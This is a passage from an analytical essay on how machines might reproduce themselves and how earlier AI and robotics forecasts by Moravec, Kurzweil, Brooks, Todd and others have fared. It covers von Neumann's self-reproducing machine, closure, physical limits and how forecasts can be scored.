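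Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that another obstacle prevents AI from building on what it discovers. A neural network trained on a new task tends to lose what it knew before unless developers show it old examples again. The new mathematical proofs show that models can make discoveries anyway, and developers can include those discoveries when they train the next model. AI can therefore still build on its discoveries, but more slowly and only with help from people or expensive training runs.

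### Von Neumann's machine

Better software doesn't mine copper. For machines to carry on without people, they must also reproduce their own hardware, and in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this in principle. His design has a constructor that builds any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two. It also carries a description of all three parts. It reproduces like this:

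1. The constructor reads the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. The controller gives the duplicate to the new machine and switches it on.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. This avoids an infinite regress, because the description does not have to contain a description of itself. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this logic before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

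He later designed a version on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. This showed that a machine can reproduce without contradiction, even when it is complex enough to build many other machines. But in his first version, the machine floated among ready-made parts and only had to find and assemble them, whereas a real machine would also need a source of parts such as motors and computer chips.

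### The closure problem

Engineers say a system has closure if it can make everything it needs to reproduce. RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it. A 1980 NASA study described an automated factory on the Moon, still unbuilt, that would start from about 100 tonnes of equipment and build copies of itself from lunar soil.

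Partial closure helps at first, because a factory that makes most of its own mass needs few imports. For example, a 100-tonne factory that could make 96% of a copy would need only 4 tonnes of parts from elsewhere for each one. But after twenty doublings there would be about a million factories, and building them would have taken more than 4 million tonnes of imported parts. From then on, the factories could multiply only as fast as outside suppliers could increase production of those parts.

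Measuring closure by weight also understates the difficulty. Chips might be a tiny share of a robot's mass, but making them requires some of the most complicated factories in the world, with suppliers in many countries. A factory with 99% closure by weight could still be unable to make the parts that are hardest to produce. The Earth's economy does have closure, since it produces all its own machines, but people currently do much of the work.

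### How fast could robots multiply?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publishers call rough, discusses what would happen if robots replaced those people. In its forecast, AI would first direct human workers more efficiently, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Fully automated factories would come next, followed by machines that build on an atomic scale.

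Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, the stock of robots could double in about a year. One of its calculations starts from 2022, when American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all that output were new factories and equipment, the stock of both would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night under better management might shorten that to a year or less.

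The other calculation assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but new factories take a year or two to build. Forethought therefore lengthens the doubling time before allowing for cheaper design and management. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

A year is plausible as an order of magnitude if one accepts the starting assumption. But that assumption includes robots that can do everything a human worker can, and developing them is most of the problem. The factory calculation also assumes that manufacturers could easily switch from making cars, food and medicines to making more factories.

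Forethought uses animals to estimate the fastest rate at which machines could reproduce themselves. Under ideal conditions, a pair of fruit flies can become 202 adults in eight days, and a rat population can double in about six weeks (a figure from an Indian school textbook). Both animals have brains that control complicated behaviour. Forethought therefore treats days or weeks as a reasonable limit.

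Flies and rats show that physics allows complicated objects to reproduce quickly, but they don't make everything they need. They eat complex molecules that plants, yeasts and other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine picked up finished parts. A LessWrong comment on *The industrial explosion* correctly gives independence from worldwide supply chains as an advantage of living organisms, but a fruit fly depends on an entire ecosystem instead.

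Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better comparison. It builds itself from air, water, dissolved minerals and sunlight, and can double in about two days. It has no brain, but that hardly matters if AI can direct the machines from elsewhere. Duckweed shows that near-full closure is compatible with very fast growth. However, it makes only more duckweed, and does so at pond temperature. It is evidence for the last of Forethought's stages, in which machines work much as cells do, but not much evidence about factories that melt iron and etch silicon.

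Forethought also extends a trend, and arrives at doubling times of a few days or even hours. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids, each using 100 watts, as a human body does. That is a billion times as many as manufacturers had made, or about thirty doublings. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production, so thirty doublings would make robots far cheaper and faster to build.

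The materials alone make this hard to believe. If each robot weighed 50 kilograms, 10¹⁴ of them would weigh 5 trillion tonnes, which is about 2,500 years of world steel production at today's rate. Making new steel takes roughly 20 million joules per kilogram, or a billion joules per robot. A robot limited to 100 watts would need 116 days to collect that much energy, even if it used none of it for anything else. Steel robots at the population limit therefore couldn't double in number in hours, or even in weeks. Forethought says that growth must slow as matter and energy run short, but the slowdown would begin well before the learning curve reached its end.

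In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One point in their favour is that a second identical factory produces as much as the first, while making the same discovery twice adds nothing. An industry could therefore double many times without new ideas, as long as it could make all of its own equipment and had enough materials and energy.

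### What physics leaves open

Computing has physical limits too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt could power about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

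Present chips are far from this limit. An H100 uses about 700 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, a chip at the limit could be about 240,000 times as efficient. Computers that avoid erasing information might do better, and colder ones would have a lower limit.

The same figure shows why the growth in hardware can't continue for long. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for about 10⁴⁴ such operations a second at Landauer's limit. The world's AI chips perform roughly 10²² a second. If that total grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the chips would need the Sun's entire output after about 56 years, even if they ran at Landauer's limit.

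Physics, at least, allows plenty of time for expansion. At Voyager 1's speed of about 17 kilometres a second, a probe would take roughly 75,000 years to travel the distance to the nearest star. At 1% of the speed of light, it could cross the Milky Way in 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. So no physical law obviously rules out Moravec's vision of space filled with thought, at least within our galaxy.

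The fact that physics allows something is weak evidence that it will happen, because physics allows countless things that never happen. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003. The technology worked, but no airliner has flown that fast since because too few people would pay for it.

A forecast can come true only if physics allows it, but learning that physics allows it is often weak evidence that it will. Suppose you give some distant outcome a 10% chance, and you think 90% of similar outcomes that never happen are physically possible. Learning that this one is physically possible should raise your estimate only to 11%. If you learned that it was physically impossible, you could drop the forecast.

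Expansion into space still depends on whether machines can achieve closure far from the Earth and whether anyone will want them to go. Competition might provide a motive, as Moravec thought, but machines with plenty of energy near the Sun could prefer to stay where messages don't take years to arrive.

### Five steps at 80%

The forecast requires five steps: faster computers, human-level AI, machines with human physical skill, machines that build their successors unaided, and expansion into space. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecaster who gives each step those odds should therefore consider the full sequence unlikely.

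Eighty per cent is generous for the last two steps. If they have a 30% chance each, the total falls below 5%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose human-level AI and skilled robot hands each have a 50% chance overall. Human-level AI would probably help to design the hands. If it raises their chance to 90%, the chance of getting both is 45%, rather than the 25% found by multiplying the two overall figures.

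Dividing almost any outcome into enough steps can also make it look improbable. Twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, give a combined probability of only 36%. Yudkowsky has criticised this as the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people give each step a modest-sounding probability, forget that success in the early steps should make them more confident about the later ones, and leave out other ways of reaching the same end.

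Those other ways can raise the total probability considerably. Machines might spread into space while people still supplied their chips and chose their destinations, in which case factories would not have to run unaided. If this alternative has a 20% chance of succeeding when the main chain fails, the total rises from 33% to 46%. A third route that works in a tenth of the remaining cases brings it to about 52%. Again, each figure must be conditional on the earlier routes failing, since a war that stopped the first route would probably stop the others.

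There are also other routes to superintelligence. Chalmers mentions enhancing human brains, and running copies of brains on faster hardware until they find a better method. He also notes that the process could start below human level, with a program that was good only at improving itself. An argument against one route therefore lowers the probability of superintelligence by less than it seems to. It weakens a forecast more if the forecast gives a date, because the alternatives may take much longer.

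### "If and then"

Nordmann's main complaint in *If and Then* is that people who use such chains drop the "if" along the way. A writer might begin with "if machines ever design their own successors, then we must decide who controls them" and end by expecting readers to worry about the decision as though the machines were on their way. Nordmann thinks this wastes scarce ethical attention on imagined futures and takes it away from technologies that already affect people.

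If an event has a 5% chance, a serious problem that is certain to follow from it also has a 5% chance of arising in that way. Describing the problem in detail makes it more vivid but no more likely. Nordmann is right that much writing about superintelligence moves from describing a problem vividly to treating it as likely.

But a 5% chance can be worth a lot of attention. People insure houses against fires that will probably never happen. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion justifies thinking about what form it might take and how to influence it, because an explosion could lead to cures for all known diseases or to the end of the human race.

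High stakes don't determine when to do the work, though. Thorstad warns that safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for later systems, and that future researchers will know more. That is a strong reason to postpone work on machines that might exist in a century, such as writing laws for a robot colony around another star. It is a much weaker reason to postpone work on AI that helps to develop its own successors, because present models already do some of that development. Somebody should be checking the code they write for the next models.

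## How have past forecasts fared?

Moravec, Kurzweil, Brooks and many AI researchers have made predictions whose dates have passed, so these can be checked, although it is too early to check forecasts about self-reproducing factories or machines beyond the solar system.

### Marking a forecast

The simplest way to judge a forecaster is to count how many predictions came true. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, does this for its own predictions about the following year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were partly right. The hit rate is therefore 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their hit rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and it advises readers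 to be suspicious of the partial hits.

Counting hits also ignores difficulty. Someone who predicts every morning that no large earthquake will strike Tokyo that day will nearly always be right. A fairer method is to ask for probabilities and grade them with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

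This method penalizes overconfidence, which is common in forecasts about AI. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

Forecasters' track record also depends on which predictions are counted. People remember the ones that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong, and some scorecards have the same bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one was a hit, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Loud predictions are probably bolder than most, so this hit rate can't be generalized to all forecasters.

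One of the four misses was a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which didn't specify whose code. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding tool said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The prediction was therefore roughly right if it referred to Anthropic, but wrong if it referred to all the world's programmers.

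### Moravec's timetable, 35 years on

Moravec's 1991 timetable was most accurate about hardware. He expected the first universal robots to need a billion operations per second, a thousand times what a desktop computer could then do, and thought this would be available within about a decade. Personal computers reached that speed around 2000. He estimated the whole brain's capacity at ten trillion operations per second and expected computers to match it in less than fifty years. By 2017 a $699 graphics card could reach that speed, at least in the repetitive arithmetic such cards do well.

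Moravec came to expect less from a given amount of hardware, though. In 1991 he thought a billion operations per second was enough to match a reptile. Moravec (2003) judged that the best robots were no smarter than the first tiny vertebrates, and in 2004 he wrote that self-navigating vehicles with about a billion operations per second had the brainpower of a guppy. By his own assessment, the decade he had forecast for the reptile stage was well under way and the stage had not begun.

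His methods, physical abilities and sales need separate marks:

| Stage and due date | Method | Physical ability in 2026 | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs, 2000–2010 | Already existed | Robots climb stairs but can't reliably handle most household objects | Many single-purpose machines, no universal robot |
| Learning from reward, 2010–2020 | On time | Owners can't train a household robot with "good" and "bad" | Robots did not find jobs everywhere |
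| Rehearsal in simulation, 2020–2030 | On time | Works well for running, poorly for kitchens | Too early to mark |
| Reasoning, 2030–2040 | About ten years early | Models can plan jobs that robots can't carry out | Reasoning programs sell well without a body |

The methods arrived roughly in the order he forecast, but he expected each generation to be a finished machine that could cope with the physical world before the next one appeared. Engineers reached the third generation's method without building a robot that could do the first generation's job. He forecast a robot that can "manipulate most objects" by 2010, and sixteen years after that date there still isn't one.

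Moravec expected one kind of robot to do many jobs by running different programs, as a personal computer does. His examples for the first generation included cleaning bathrooms, cooking gourmet meals, tuning up a particular make of car, investigating bomb threats and fetching goods in warehouses. By 2010 robots were doing the last two, but a different kind of robot did each job, and people steered the bomb robots by remote control.

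Moravec (1998) was right that people would buy household robots, but he overestimated how much intelligence the robots would need. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* describes a vacuum cleaner with twelve small cameras, a 1,000-MIPS computer and a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. The Roomba, which went on sale in 2002 for about $200, originally had no camera or map and navigated largely by bumping into things. Brooks, who helped to found the company that made it, reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In 24 years, sales of these robots have not paid for a general-purpose household robot.

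### Kurzweil at ten and twenty years

Kurzweil's record offers a fairly clean test of how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has one chapter of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them (86%) entirely or essentially correct.

To get an independent score, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, divided Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to assess them. They rated about 42% true or weakly true, roughly half the share Kurzweil had claimed. One clear failure was the prediction that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer.

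In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements Kurzweil had made about 2019. The volunteers judged more than half of them outright false. Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by then and a $1,000 computer to match the human brain, but no computer at that price yet reaches his own estimate of the brain's computing power.

The predictions came from the same author and book, so the extra ten years probably explain much of the difference. But Kurzweil was also more ambitious about 2019, and ambitious predictions fail more often however far ahead they look. Some of his predictions failed because he got the timing wrong. For example, he expected spoken conversation with computers to be routine by 2019, but it became common a few years later.

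Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had looked at a much wider group of forecasters in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. This is close to Platt's joke that AI is always thirty years away, though the gap is somewhat shorter. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

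Armstrong and Sotala's paper is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which turned out to be wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, traced the error to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of dates doesn't depend on that comparison. A date about twenty years away is still weak evidence by itself, because people have been giving that answer for decades.

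### Brooks's "no earlier than"

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well but that he was a little too optimistic overall. For comparison, he lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

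His record deserves respect, but a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expected. He predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction counts as correct, even though he now calls it "probably wildly optimistic". His score therefore shows that he is good at spotting hype, but it is weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen.

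The most awkward case is a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them wherever they like in part of a major American city. Brooks predicted that this would arrive no earlier than 2032. By the start of 2025 he agreed that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, but he did not mark himself wrong, because remote staff still helped the cars. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble a prediction but fall short of what companies had promised. The distinction is reasonable, but many passengers in a car with no driver would say that his date was eight years too late.

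He doesn't always choose the interpretation that favours him. He expected conversational programs that keep track of long-term context to be in use by 2025, and later marked that forecast as too optimistic. ChatGPT could already remember details between conversations in 2024, so another grader might have given him the point.

Brooks admits he missed two things. He predicted that the next big idea in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody was already working on it. Language models fit this prediction well, but he had no idea that they would be what emerged. He also didn't foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year. Physical technology can spread quickly once it works and has a customer, and SpaceX itself was the customer for about half of these launches.

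In 2025 he added five predictions for the decade to 2036. Besides the forecast that robot hands will remain "pathetic", he expects that:

- successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly instead of running conventional calculations;
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will settle whether self-driving taxis succeed in the United States, depending mainly on how often people have to intervene;
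- researchers will develop several candidates to replace today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner will emerge;
- the useful language models will be those that can explain which data led to an answer, surrounded by other software that restricts what they do.

These will be harder to score than the predictions of 2018. "Pathetic" has no threshold, and people could disagree about what counts as a clear winner.

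### Forecasts that were too slow

Most recent forecasts about AI software have erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included several forecasts of his own:

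| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
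| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so models that score very low on a test can be much closer to a high score than they seem.

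Almost all forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In December 2024 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a $1 million prize each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86. A panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did better, giving a median probability of 60% by 2040, though its question also counted solutions that AI had substantially helped with. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the panel's experts gave only 30%.

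A similar surprise had already occurred in 2022. The year before, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt had paid professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score was 50.3%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites evidence that AI experts underestimated progress on such tests by even more than the forecasters did.

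However, some people got the pace right. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about the software test SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and models reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

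In early 2025, this group expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd, in August 2025, expected by the end of 2026. The difference was probably due to who was forecasting. Most of the 421 had come through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI did advance quickly in 2025, so people who had expected it to made good forecasts.

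The best-known success among longer-range forecasts is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A program that predicts text could become a chatbot, then write notes to itself while working out an answer, then work in teams whose members check one another's results. All of that happened roughly when he said it would. He also expected that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots and AI would have had no effect on economic growth.

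He was also wrong about some important things. He thought that AI propaganda would divide Americans into groups with separate technology, and that companies would build chip factories much faster than they did. He expected AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they came from training on programming, mathematics and web research.

Kokotajlo's essay is famous partly because it did well. If a thousand people had written such stories in 2021, each with a 1% chance of looking this good five years later, about ten would have succeeded. Luck is a less likely explanation for his success because he gave his reasoning in advance and it held up, but this is still only one essay.

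### Which kinds of forecast go wrong?

Together these records suggest that the direction of the error depends on the subject:

| Kind of forecast | Usual error | Example | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Fairly small | Moravec's billion operations per second by about 2000 | Kurzweil's $1,000 brain by 2019 |
| Tests of AI software | Too cautious since about 2021 | FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
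| Physical robots | Too optimistic | Moravec's first generation, self-driving cars | Waymo's taxis, judged by Brooks's date |
| Deployment | Mixed | Revenue from AI too low, household robots too high | Todd's revenue forecast may prove too high |
| Social effects | Too dramatic | AI propaganda, public alarm | Little effect on economic growth, as most expected |

Deployment forecasts go wrong in both directions because they combine guesses about machines and customers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, so they still needed radiologists. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only read scans.

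Hinton was wrong mainly about hospitals. Regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. Public opinion has also been hard to predict. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

Different people made the software and robot forecasts in the table, which may explain why the software forecasts look too cautious and the robot forecasts too optimistic. The robot predictions came largely from roboticists and from executives whose companies were selling cars, while many of the software predictions came from superforecasters and academics, who had no product to promote.

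A survey that Grace ran in 2016 avoids this problem, since the same AI researchers answered both kinds of question. Their median answers implied that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and that AI would write a good high-school history essay by about 2026. AI could write the essay about four years earlier than they expected, but they were too optimistic about laundry folding, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* still called "unconquered" in 2023. Robots now fold clothes in demonstrations, but slowly.

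Across all 32 milestones in the survey, not just that pair of questions, Asterisk judged that the researchers had got the pace "just right" by 2023. This suggests that their errors on individual tasks largely cancelled out.

Some earlier software forecasts were too optimistic. Moravec's first forecast, from 1974, put human-level machines in the mid-1980s, and the economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both dates passed about forty years ago without such machines appearing. The overcautious forecasts come from roughly the last decade, when software improved unusually fast. If progress slowed, the same forecasters could easily overshoot, because they have learned to raise their estimates.

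Kokotajlo disputes the idea that optimists about AI always underestimate how long physical things take. His own essay was wrong about chip factories, but it was right not to predict a boom in self-driving cars. State of AI Report was too pessimistic about investment in humanoid robots. It predicted that funding would tail off, but investors kept investing even though the robots had yet to do much useful work.

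### From next year to 2060

Forecasts for 2060 can't be scored for accuracy yet, but the way people revise them is informative. If you expect human-level AI in 2060 but are fairly sure that next year you will say 2055, you have a reason to say 2055 now. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore be about as likely to move the date earlier as later.

Grace's surveys of AI researchers have given progressively earlier dates for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median date as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. These revisions suggest that the researchers were slow to react to progress. Moravec moved his dates later throughout his career, as if he was slow to react to disappointment.

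The researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2024 survey, their dates for AI doing every task and for automating every occupation were still 56 years apart. A gap that large between two similar questions makes it hard to say what a good score would be. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

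People who follow AI more closely revise their dates substantially, in both directions. In early 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. In February 2026, Observer reports, they judged that progress was running at about two thirds of the scenario's pace and moved their date for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032.

Nine months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), based on new METR estimates, that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. That is a narrower milestone than human-level AI, so the two dates aren't directly comparable. Still, a forecast that can change this much within a year can't be precise about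 the 2050s.

Good short-range scores are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Todd's forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all depended on whether AI would keep improving at its new speed. Once it did, most of them were bound to be too low, so they were closer to one test than to five independent ones. Long-range tests are rarer still, since even Brooks's 32 years of scoring can fit only three consecutive ten-year forecasts.

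An S-curve looks exponential at first, so even a perfect record of short-term forecasts may not show which of two opposite long-range forecasts is right. Suppose one forecaster expects exponential growth and another expects an S-curve with a ceiling a thousand times today's level. When the exponential has grown tenfold, the two curves differ by only 1%, so both forecasts would be nearly correct whichever curve growth followed. When the exponential has grown ten-thousandfold, it is eleven times as high as the S-curve.
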